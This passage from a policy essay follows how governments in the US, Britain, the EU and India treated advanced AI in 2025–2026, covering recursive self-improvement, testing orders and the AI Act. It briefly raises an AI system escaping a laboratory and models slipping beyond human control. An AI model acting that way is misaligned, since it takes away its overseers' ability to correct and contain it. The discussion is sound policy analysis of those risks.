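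But the White House wanted a "try-first" culture to speed up adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to give people time to adjust. A government that removed the delays would also remove some of that time. Their essay doesn't argue for a race either, since it implies that governments should worry less about who invents the next model and more about whether their schools and hospitals can use the current one.

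The thesis that AI is a normal technology is hard to test. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many people who had come to accept the thesis after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 might not have understood it, because it isn't a claim about how good the next model will be. That was honest, but it also means that a much better model wouldn't refute the thesis. They also call their view almost tautological, and it would be useful to know what they would accept as evidence against it. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it is another argument about motives.

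Narayanan and Kapoor's account is convincing for effects that have to wait until AI spreads and millions of people change how they work, such as economic growth and most job losses. It mostly holds for military strength too, because forces have to buy the systems and train with them. It is much less convincing for the dangers that made the Biden administration write about frontier models. A cyberattack needs only one capable user, and an AI system could escape from a laboratory without any users.

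### AI that speeds up AI research

The arguments of Sacks and the two computer scientists both depend on a feedback loop not taking hold, or not mattering much if it does. Evidence about this has grown since 2025, because AI companies now use AI for a good deal of their own research.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that the main American laboratories would automate large fractions of their research and engineering. It forecast that within a year or two each laboratory's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems working around the clock. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he now believed AI research would be automated from end to end, and that the future after that would be almost impossible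 to forecast. Anthropic benefits when people believe such predictions, but Clark said he held this view reluctantly and wasn't sure society was ready.

These are forecasts. The best measurement so far is METR's estimate from November 2026, which the AI Futures Project used to calculate that AI was multiplying Anthropic's pace of progress by about 1.7. That is a large effect for a technology that Sacks had said still needed heavy prompting and checking. But it isn't an intelligence explosion, partly because humans still do some of the work.

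Suppose AI does part of the research process instantly and the rest takes as long as before. If the slow part is 59% of the original work, research goes 1.7 times as fast. If people have to supervise a fifth of the work, a company's research can't go more than five times as fast, however capable its models are, so Sacks was right that human direction limits what AI can do. But the smaller the slow part gets, the more each further cut raises the speed. Cutting it from 59% to 49% raises the speed only from 1.7 to about 2 times the original, whereas cutting it from 15% to 5% raises it from about 7 to 20 times. An official who waits for a large speed-up before acting may therefore have little time left once it arrives.

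Besides supervision, experiments also slow research down, because they take time on expensive chips. A hundred thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their day waiting to use them. This is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory with fifty times the workforce would make progress fifty times as fast.

A defender of the "normal technology" view can also say that none of this has much to do with the wider economy. According to the publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan thinks that AI would still spread slowly even with recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The writer Derek Thompson, who admires the essay but asks what happens if it is wrong, notes that employment and wages have risen for radiologists, who once seemed likely to lose their jobs. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot yet fully do any job that existed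 in 2022, "not even translator or customer support associate".

But the usual delays in adoption hardly apply in an AI laboratory. The people who invent the model are also its first users. They trust it more than a hospital does, understand its faults, and need no regulator's approval to let it write code. AI could therefore transform AI research within a couple of years while most offices carried on much as before. In that case, Narayanan would be right about the economy and Clark about the laboratories. A government that followed economic statistics, as the Action Plan's proposed research hub on AI and work was meant to do, would see little sign of the change.

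Sacks may have judged the position correctly in 2025, but his conclusion is a poor guide by late 2026 because it rested on observations that he himself thought might change. He named no measurement that the government could have used to tell when they had changed.

### Preparing for AGI in the same government

Some in Washington still wanted policy to address AGI. Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill for an AGI steering committee in the same month as the Action Plan. By December a version of it was law, as section 1535 of the defence authorisation act, and the Pentagon had to plan for AGI. That month Trump also ordered his attorney general to challenge state AI laws.

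This was more a disagreement about priorities than a revolt. The committee had no money of its own, and members of Congress who wanted to win the AI race could vote for it as easily as those who wanted to prepare for AGI. They needed only to think that Sacks had a fair chance of being wrong and that a few meetings of senior officials were an easy precaution. Sacks himself had said that things could change, so he had little reason to object.

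There is little sign that the White House treated the new law as part of its AI policy. When Kratsios reported to the House subcommittee in January 2026, he covered regulation, nuclear power, exports and the first lady's education pledge, but didn't mention AGI or the committee. He said the administration was approaching AI "not with fear, but with responsible boldness". The previous summer, he had told CSIS that Biden made almost all his decisions on AI out of fear of hypothetical risks. Within months of his testimony, the administration was asking companies to let it examine their most advanced models before release.

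## 2025 and 2026: Britain, the European Union and India give other reasons

Unlike officials in Washington and Beijing, those in London, Brussels and Delhi mostly can't imagine being first to build AGI, so they need other reasons for their policies on advanced AI. In 2025 and 2026 they usually talked about growth, scarce computing power and dependence on foreign companies, but two leaders also talked about how capable AI might become. In May 2025 the president of the European Commission said she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, and in November 2026 the British prime minister warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

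### Britain moves from safety to security and growth

Britain had taken the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously in its 2021 strategy, and in 2023 it hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name emphasized weapons, cyberattacks and crime, which are easier to explain to voters than the risk of an AI system pursuing the wrong goals.

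Ministers based their wider case for AI on growth. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a story in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025* about the Soviet official in charge of microchips during the Cold War, who got hold of an American chip and ordered his engineers to copy it exactly. American companies kept improving their chips faster than the Soviets could copy them. Kyle thought AI was repeating this history and that Britain "must think like the US". The story is a good argument for doing original research, but it doesn't show what Britain should try to build.

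By the spring of 2026 his successor, Liz Kendall, was talking more about dependence. Kaye's *Britain must shape AI future* reports her warning that Britain could be at the "mercy and whim" of a future shaped elsewhere. Five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. According to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026), she promised a plan for British AI hardware and wanted Britain to work with its allies. In *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, she also promised to back more British AI companies, both to help the economy and to gain "greater sovereign control". Control is harder to achieve this way, because a British start-up may well rent its computers from one of the same five companies.

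Her colleague Narayan, in *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, argued that Britain has to own more technology before it can expect to influence it. The AI Security Institute is a partial counterexample, because it gave Britain some influence over how other countries test models even though foreign companies owned all the best-known models.

The British prime minister was less specific in *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* (UK government, 2026). He said Britain could ignore AI, remove the guardrails completely, or take a third path that backs British business without forgetting whom progress should serve. Hardly anyone defends the first two options, so his audience learned little about how much growth he would give up for safety.

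### Burnham's reasons for a line in the sand

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that by September he was saying that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. He wanted to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to broker a global agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) says he presented Britain as an "honest broker". That role is more plausible for a country that isn't trying to reach AGI first.

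He gave his fullest reasons on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets them out. He said frontier models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected. Their development might soon involve few humans or none, he said, and AI could then improve itself in ways that people couldn't fully understand or be sure of controlling. He therefore wanted nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

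Burnham was worried about recursive self-improvement, which he said "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He didn't give a date, and his argument, like the worry about non-aligned AGI in the 2021 strategy, didn't depend on competition with a rival. Recursive self-improvement is a more useful trigger for policy than AGI, because officials can measure how much of a laboratory's research AI is doing without first agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

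Burnham drew on conversations with the heads of AI laboratories and on a letter from the AI Security Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell. They wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

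They cited the companies' own figures as evidence that AI was already building AI. OpenAI put the price of its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work. The price of the agents' work may be very different from its value, and Anthropic's figure means that people still led about three-quarters of the work. The figures support Burnham's claim that the tipping point is approaching, but they don't show how close it is. The institute's point about missing methods is more important, and it would hold even if both companies had exaggerated.

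Burnham wants an agreement he calls the "Manchester Compact". It has four guardrails, some of which would be much easier to check than others.

| Guardrail | Could a company comply today? |
|---|---|
| AI does what we want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Not with confidence, since nobody knows a method that ensures it |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Yes |
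| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | Yes, if developers give them access |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors | Hard to say, because no test would settle it |

If governments took the first guardrail literally, they would have to stop companies from releasing most frontier models. They will more likely treat it as an aspiration and argue about the second and third. They should be able to agree on the general principle, which Xi Jinping had stated in almost the same words in Washington two months earlier, but deciding what it forbids is hard.

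At home, Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI and chaired it himself. The recent Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so it doesn't show how much the government would spend on loss of control alone. A parliamentary committee had called for an AI bill in September, but the prime minister promised a cyber security bill instead, partly because of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought AI tools had made possible. He asked AI companies to be transparent rather than requiring it, and offered to test their models.

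### How the Commission arrived at "next year"

The European Commission proposes the EU's laws and drafts its budget. Its president said on 20 May 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

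Von der Leyen had been more careful three months earlier, in February 2025, when she told world leaders in Paris that "some expect" such models within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). By May she was saying "we" instead of "some", which presented the forecast as the Commission's own.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request to find out who those people were. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually supplied statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. All three run companies that gain when governments expect AI to improve quickly.

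Her comparison with 2050 also presented a difference between two groups of people as a change of mind. She said officials had designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020, and surveys of AI researchers in those years gave a date of roughly 2050. The new date came from company executives, who had probably also been asked about different things. Grace and colleagues' surveys allow a fairer comparison because they used the same question each time. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' 50% date for all tasks moved 14 years closer, a large change but smaller than the 24 years in her comparison.

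On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). In their letter, reproduced in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, they also wanted the Commission to have independent scientific advice and thought no data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning.

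A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was "not predicting human-level AI next year" and was saying only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. This is just about consistent with the speech, since approaching human reasoning isn't the same as reaching it, but it is a much weaker claim than most listeners would have taken from "we expect".

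The scientists were right about how the Commission had put its timeline together. They were less convincing about the forecast itself, because executives can make correct predictions even when they have a product to sell. Many people would say that AI did approach human reasoning in 2026, given the results that Chen and colleagues cited in *Nature* and GPT-6 Astra's later scores on unfamiliar games. If they are right, the Commission's forecast was correct, although the Commission had not checked it.

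Von der Leyen didn't need the claim to make her argument. She wanted a more flexible budget, because the EU allocates 90% of the money at the start of a seven-year period and can't know what will happen by the end. Uncertainty about AI is enough to support that argument, and a confident forecast for the following year, if anything, weakens it, because a government that knew what was coming could plan for it.

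In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) say they think the same speculation has influenced policy. They quote the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission predicts that the next frontier models will bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also object to the Commission's own chatbot project, which costs about €7 million over three years, and to its plan to triple data centre capacity. The quoted prediction is good evidence that the Commission had AGI in mind, but the spending is weaker evidence because it could make sense without AGI.

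In Paris, von der Leyen announced that the EU aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion. Some of the money would pay for "gigafactories" to train very large models. But she said Europe should focus on adopting AI "behind the frontier", in industries where it already has data and expertise.

### How EU law covers powerful models

The Commission used the term AGI in its plan, but EU legislators left it out of the AI Act they adopted in 2024. The Act instead regulates "general-purpose AI models", which show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers generally have to document these models and publish a summary of the training data.

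The law adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced ones available. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The cluster described in that order would perform that many operations in about 28 hours at full speed. Developers must test such a model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. The preamble gives examples of systemic risks, including models that copy themselves or train other models.

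EU law therefore covers some of the worst dangers that people associate with AGI without having to define AGI. It is also stricter than the American measures of 2023 and 2024, because developers have to do more than report and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

One weakness is that the duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market. They may not cover an AI that an American laboratory uses only for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would start. Staffing is another weakness. On 31 July 2026, just before the Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers over these models, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the new team had 38 people.

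### India's case for small models

India's finance ministry publishes an Economic Survey every year before the budget. In early 2026 its economists included a chapter, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, arguing that India should not try to match the frontier companies. They noted that India had 3% of the world's data centres, while high-income countries had 73%. They added that training large models takes money, electricity and water that households and other industries also need, and that American export controls limited sales of the best chips.

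They recommended small models that could run on phones and ordinary computers, each built for a particular job. Their examples of AI already in use in India included screening for breast cancer, detecting leaks in Bengaluru's water supply and warning of landslides in the Himalayas. They also saw an advantage in starting late, because India could avoid the debts and energy-hungry designs of early starters.

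To test whether money alone could solve the chip problem, the economists simulated the growth of Indian data centres over ten years.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | What held operators back |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Indian demand grows 24% a year | Finance at first, then chips for most of the period |
| High foreign demand | Foreign demand grows almost twice as fast | Finance for much longer, then chips |
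| High Indian demand and easy finance | Indian demand grows 32% a year | Chips, sooner than in the baseline |

Chips were the lasting bottleneck in each case, partly because the exercise assumed that operators had to wait a minimum time for chips and were not certain to get them. The economists called the exercise a stress test, not a forecast, but it does show that cheap loans don't help much when foreign suppliers decide who gets the chips.

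Jobs were another reason, because India has a large workforce and many people doing the routine office work that AI does well. The economists therefore wanted a council to sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", depending partly on whether workers could adjust. India's economists were unusual in suggesting that a government might slow adoption, since the White House wanted a "try-first" culture and the European Commission was promoting an "AI first" policy.

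They didn't discuss AGI, but they came close in a box on the future of office work. It described a scenario from a paper by Pascual Restrepo, in which AI gradually makes human thinking economically irrelevant, as a "low probability, high-impact event". They then turned to a future they found more likely, in which people supply judgment and direction. As with the White House's 2016 report, setting aside an unlikely disaster is reasonable only if the disaster isn't too large, and this one could be very large for a country that exports office work.

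Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, defended small models at Davos in January 2026 by saying that they handled nearly 95% of the world's AI work, according to News On AIR's *Future of AI will be shaped by smaller, efficient models* (2026). In an interview after the Delhi summit, he said they could meet more than 90% of uses. Even if both figures are right, the share of uses is a poor measure of importance. The remaining few per cent could include finding unknown software flaws or automating AI research, and one such use might matter more than a million customer-service chats.

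The minister and the economists also meant different things by "small". The 12 Indian models Vaishnaw described in Davos have between 50 and 120 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the largest would need 120 gigabytes of memory, far more than any phone has. Training it on ten trillion tokens (an invented figure) would take about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, not far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Vaishnaw was building models larger than the economists' phone-sized tools but smaller than those at the frontier. He expected India to run most of its AI work on home-grown models within a year, according to Business Today's *India to run most AI work on sovereign models within a year* (2026).

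Kapoor and Saad point out a disadvantage of arriving late that the economists overlooked. Foreign AI companies are already established in India, and Indian firms use their models widely, which makes it harder for domestic AI companies to grow. The economists' plan also relies on open models, and foreign companies make most of the best ones. India can keep the models it has already downloaded but can't make those companies release new ones.

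### The Delhi summit and a shared body of evidence

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists the seven themes of the New Delhi Declaration: human capital, access, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, sharing AI resources, and growth. Only the theme of trustworthy systems is close to the summits' original subject, AI safety.

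Bhavsar (2026), in *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI*, reports that the United States, China, Britain and the EU all signed the declaration. These governments disagree about a lot, and they could probably all sign because the declaration required little of them. Still, access to AI is a real concern for most of the world. The question of who reaches AGI first may seem remote to a country whose farmers and clinics have hardly any AI.

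The governments at Bletchley had also commissioned an International AI Safety Report to give officials a common account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired it, and about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to advise on it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second just before the Delhi summit.

Bengio's team didn't give a date for AGI. In the first edition they wrote that progress over the coming months and years could be anywhere from slow to extremely rapid, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was within several years. In the second they wrote that progress through 2030 might level off, continue at its current pace, or speed up sharply if AI began to accelerate AI research. They also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt rules that turn out to be useless if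 they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof.

A range like this is more useful for planning than "next year", though less quotable. Von der Leyen's staff could have used it to support her point about flexibility. The first edition, which had a European nominee among its advisers, had been out for almost four months when she gave her budget speech.

### Comparing the reasons

Britain, the EU and India shared most of their reasons, though each stressed different ones. The table shows what would happen to each reason if AGI turned out to be close.

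| Reason | Who stressed it | What it supports | If AGI is close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited computing power | India | Small models and applications | Still a reason not to build it, but not a reason to ignore it |
| Dependence on foreign firms | Britain, the EU and India | Domestic suppliers and reliable allies | Much more pressing |
| Present harms | The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen | Enforcing existing rules | Still valid, but incomplete |
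| Sovereignty | Britain and India | Home-grown models | More pressing, and harder to achieve |

India's economists had good reasons to say that India can't build a frontier model, but people easily confuse this with having no need to plan for one. A country can lose jobs to a model it doesn't own, or suffer a cyberattack by someone who uses one.

Europeans saw how much they depended on American AI in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI* reports that von der Leyen responded at the G7 summit in Evian by saying it was in the interest of both Europe and the US for European companies to be able to use the best models safely. The order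 would not have affected an Indian clinic with its own small model, but that model wouldn't protect the clinic from an attacker with something like Mythos, which can find unknown security flaws and combine them into attacks.

The argument from present harms is mostly about where governments direct their attention. In *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, a press release about the letter, its supporters listed discrimination, breaches of privacy, and psychological and environmental damage, and accused von der Leyen of promoting hype instead of dealing with them. The Commission's new team has only 38 people, so it does have to choose what to look at first. But incident reports and independent tests help with both present and future dangers, so the two compete less than the critics suggested.

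Sovereignty has two meanings in these debates. Kendall, Narayan and Vaishnaw mostly wanted their countries to have their own AI companies and models. Burnham wanted elected governments to make the big decisions, rather than companies of any nationality. A country could achieve the first without the second, because a British laboratory could lose control of a system as easily as an American one.

These aims can also conflict. The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026) reports that in August von der Leyen urged European businesses to make great strides in AI, and that the French foreign minister had complained about the high cost of importing it from America and China. Companies that quickly followed von der Leyen's advice would probably have had to import more AI.

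## 2026: Washington begins testing models and renames AI

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration treated rules mainly as an obstacle, and David Sacks dismissed predictions of a sudden take-off. In June 2026 President Trump asked AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. In September he renamed the technology "Super Intelligence", and days later announced a task force to work out a policy on it. By then some of his officials wanted more oversight, others feared a slowdown, and two members of Congress had proposed a ban.

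### Mythos and the testing agreements

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model turned out to be very good at hacking. A bank can use such a model to find and repair flaws in its own software, but a criminal can use it to find the same flaws and break in. The model's effect on security therefore depends largely on who gets it first and how long they have it before everyone else does.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, see their major models before and after release. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to government testing before release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

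### The order of 2 June

Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May, but called it off because he didn't want to endanger the American lead. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) attributes the delay to worries about overregulation, and says the version he signed on 2 June provided for less oversight. The final version asked companies for 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

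*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both accounts can be right if only the 90-day figure changed between that draft and the signed text, or if the figure came from an older draft.

The number of days matters, though. In an invented example, a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies use, and defenders can fix 20 a day, so they need 50 days. With 90 days they finish in time, but with 30 they have fixed only 600 when the model reaches more people. AI may speed up the search for flaws, but people still have to test each repair and get thousands of organisations to install it.

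Under the order, a company would give the government up to 30 days with a model before passing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so that they could strengthen their defences before its release. Trump set no length for this second period, so a cautious company could make it long enough for the partners to finish that work.

The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places nearly all its duties on the government.

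| Who | What the order provides for | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Issue binding security directives to civilian agencies within 30 days | Yes |
| Treasury | Set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to find software flaws and coordinate repairs | Yes for the Treasury, no for companies |
| National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | Develop a secret test of models' hacking ability within 60 days | Yes |
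| Attorney general | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Yes |
| AI developers | Ask whether a model is covered, give early access, and help choose the trusted partners | No |

Trump also wrote that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorised a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. A company could therefore ignore the procedure without breaking the order.

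### How the June order picks out dangerous models

The order applies to "covered frontier models" but doesn't define them. The head of the NSA decides which models are covered, based on how well they do in the secret test. President Biden had based his reporting threshold on the computing power used in training. A test of ability is a better measure of danger, because it can identify a small model that hacks well and exclude a large one that is harmless.

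But officials can't use the test until the model exists and someone hands it over, and the developer most likely to refuse may be the one with most to hide. The secrecy is understandable, since publishing the test would show developers how to stay just below the threshold and reveal to foreign intelligence services what the NSA worries about. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

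The test would also miss a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift here from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. Trump still included safety requirements in a memorandum he issued on 5 June, which aimed to make the best models broadly available to national security staff. The systems they adopted had to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

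The Research Service also noted that developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the problems. It added that the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that collecting sensitive details about every leading model in one place would give spies a good reason to attack it.

Later in June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed that it could use compulsion when it wanted to. After that, a company might hesitate to refuse a voluntary review. This probably made the review more effective than one would expect from its text, but also less predictable, because companies couldn't tell from the order what would get a model suspended.

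### Why Trump said he was acting

Trump briefly explained his reasons in the June order. He wrote that America led in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He added that advanced AI made the nation stronger but raised new national security considerations that agencies had to address together. He didn't mention AGI or give a date for any future capability.

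The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a continuation of earlier policy. It called Trump the "most forward leaning President on innovation" and listed the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies among his achievements. Still, asking to see a model before release is a form of oversight, though a mild one, and the administration had spent most of 2025 arguing against that kind of oversight.

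### Renaming AI

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also said that America was ahead of China "by a lot".

A week later Trump signed an order making the name official, hours after a White House lunch at which nearly two dozen technology leaders discussed AI's risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). The order required federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers, but didn't require them to rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

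*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the reasons Trump gave in the order. He wrote that the technology had gone far beyond what people imagined when they first used the term "artificial intelligence", a name the computer scientist John McCarthy chose in 1955. He wrote that current systems did much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that they helped Americans do things that were previously impossible. As these systems improved, he argued, they increasingly represented "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

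The case against "artificial" has some merit, because the word can suggest a cheap imitation and the systems of 2026 could do things that no person had managed. But "super" is also misleading, because it suggests that AI is better than people at everything.

Trump defined Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the order is not a finding that superintelligence exists. The law's definition covers machine-based systems that pursue goals set by humans and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That includes spam filters and film recommendation software, which have existed for decades.

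The new name still makes communication harder, because an official who wants to warn colleagues about superintelligence in the usual sense now has to explain which kind she means. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress wouldn't use "SI" unless it meant a large language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Giella found that even federal agencies were using both names, for instance on a State Department page that introduced its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times.

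### The 60-day deadline

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, adds that Kratsios had to consider whether to change the references to AI in existing laws and whether the president should take further action. The deadline was 28 November, according to *The government stops saying AI* (2026) by Inside the Suits, a site that tracks whether public figures do what they say.

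It isn't publicly known whether Kratsios met the deadline. On 6 December Giella was still presenting the borrowed definition as the government's own. But Kratsios had to submit his draft to the president, so he could have delivered it on time without anyone outside the White House seeing it.

The draft could matter more than the renaming did. If Congress defined Super Intelligence as AI above some level of ability, officials would have a legal category close to AGI and would need to say how to test for it. If Congress kept the old definition, only the name would change. It would be worse if lawmakers adopted a narrower definition and also replaced every "AI" in existing law with "SI". Rules that now cover ordinary software, such as a program that screens job applicants, could then accidentally stop applying to it.

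### The accord with the companies

The White House announced an accord with AI companies on the same day as the September order. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the accord as voluntary and says it would in effect have the companies police themselves. Vice President Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

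It was hard to tell what the companies had promised. Inside the Suits found no text of the accord on the White House site on 5 October, almost a week later. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two pages that Trump posted online under the order's title. The second page had his signature and those of six technology leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. An executive order needs only the president's signature, so the other six signatures had no legal effect, but they made the companies look like partners in the policy.

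A public promise can still be useful. A company that breaks one may lose customers and employees, and a court or regulator may use the promise against it. These consequences depend on outsiders being able to read the promise and check whether the company has kept it.

Officials had a more specific defence of self-policing, based on securities law. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and others thought this law meant that outside audits and direct reports to company boards could rival traditional oversight. The reasoning seems to be that a company takes a serious legal risk if it tells investors everything is fine after an auditor has warned its board about a dangerous model.

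That would probably make boards pay attention. But securities law exists to protect investors, who can make money from a model that harms others, such as a hospital that loses its patient records to an AI-assisted attack. A company that openly tells investors its models might be catastrophic may satisfy securities law without making the models any safer.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. The other members included Kupor, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie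 Wiles.

Trump said the Force would make sure America continued to lead the world in a technology that "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution". It would also protect Americans' interests and consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. It has 120 days to do its work, which gives it until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

Its members disagree about the main question it has to answer. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles had encouraged some oversight behind the scenes, including the Commerce Department's voluntary review of models, which had already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Michael was wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition, and so was Sacks, who had left his White House post but still had influence. Kupor said there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the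 need to win, but people who agree on that can still disagree about whether a month of testing helps.

Kupor thought different agencies might end up regulating different uses of AI. That arrangement suits banks and factories, which already have regulators who understand them, better than a general model, because nobody knows in advance which agency will have to deal with it. Giella reports that the Force has since announced guidance on AI compliance, issued through the Justice Department.

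### The case for some oversight

Officials who want reviews can point to a danger that already exists. Mythos could find unknown software flaws, and the software that hospitals and utilities use has many of them. The government also has information that companies lack, such as which foreign hackers are active and which systems they have entered, so its experts may see dangers that a company's testers would miss.

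The reviews also delay releases less than they seem to. Suppose a company releases a model every 60 days, and each release must wait 30 days for review. If the company works on the next model during the review, it still releases one every 60 days, and after ten models it is one month behind its old schedule rather than ten. There may be no delay if the government tests the model while the company finishes its own checks.

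A review before release sets a company back more if it learns a lot from its customers or needs their money to train the next model. But the American lead in research depends more on what companies can build than on what they have put on sale, and a review hardly affects what they can build.

### The case against a slowdown

Sacks and Michael's worry makes more sense if today's voluntary month of review is the first step towards a licence. Officials will be blamed if they clear a model that criminals later use, but probably not if they hold back a useful one for six months, so they have a reason to ask for more time. Companies with large legal departments can tolerate the delays more easily than small companies can. Over the years, a light procedure could become slow and expensive without anyone deciding that it should.

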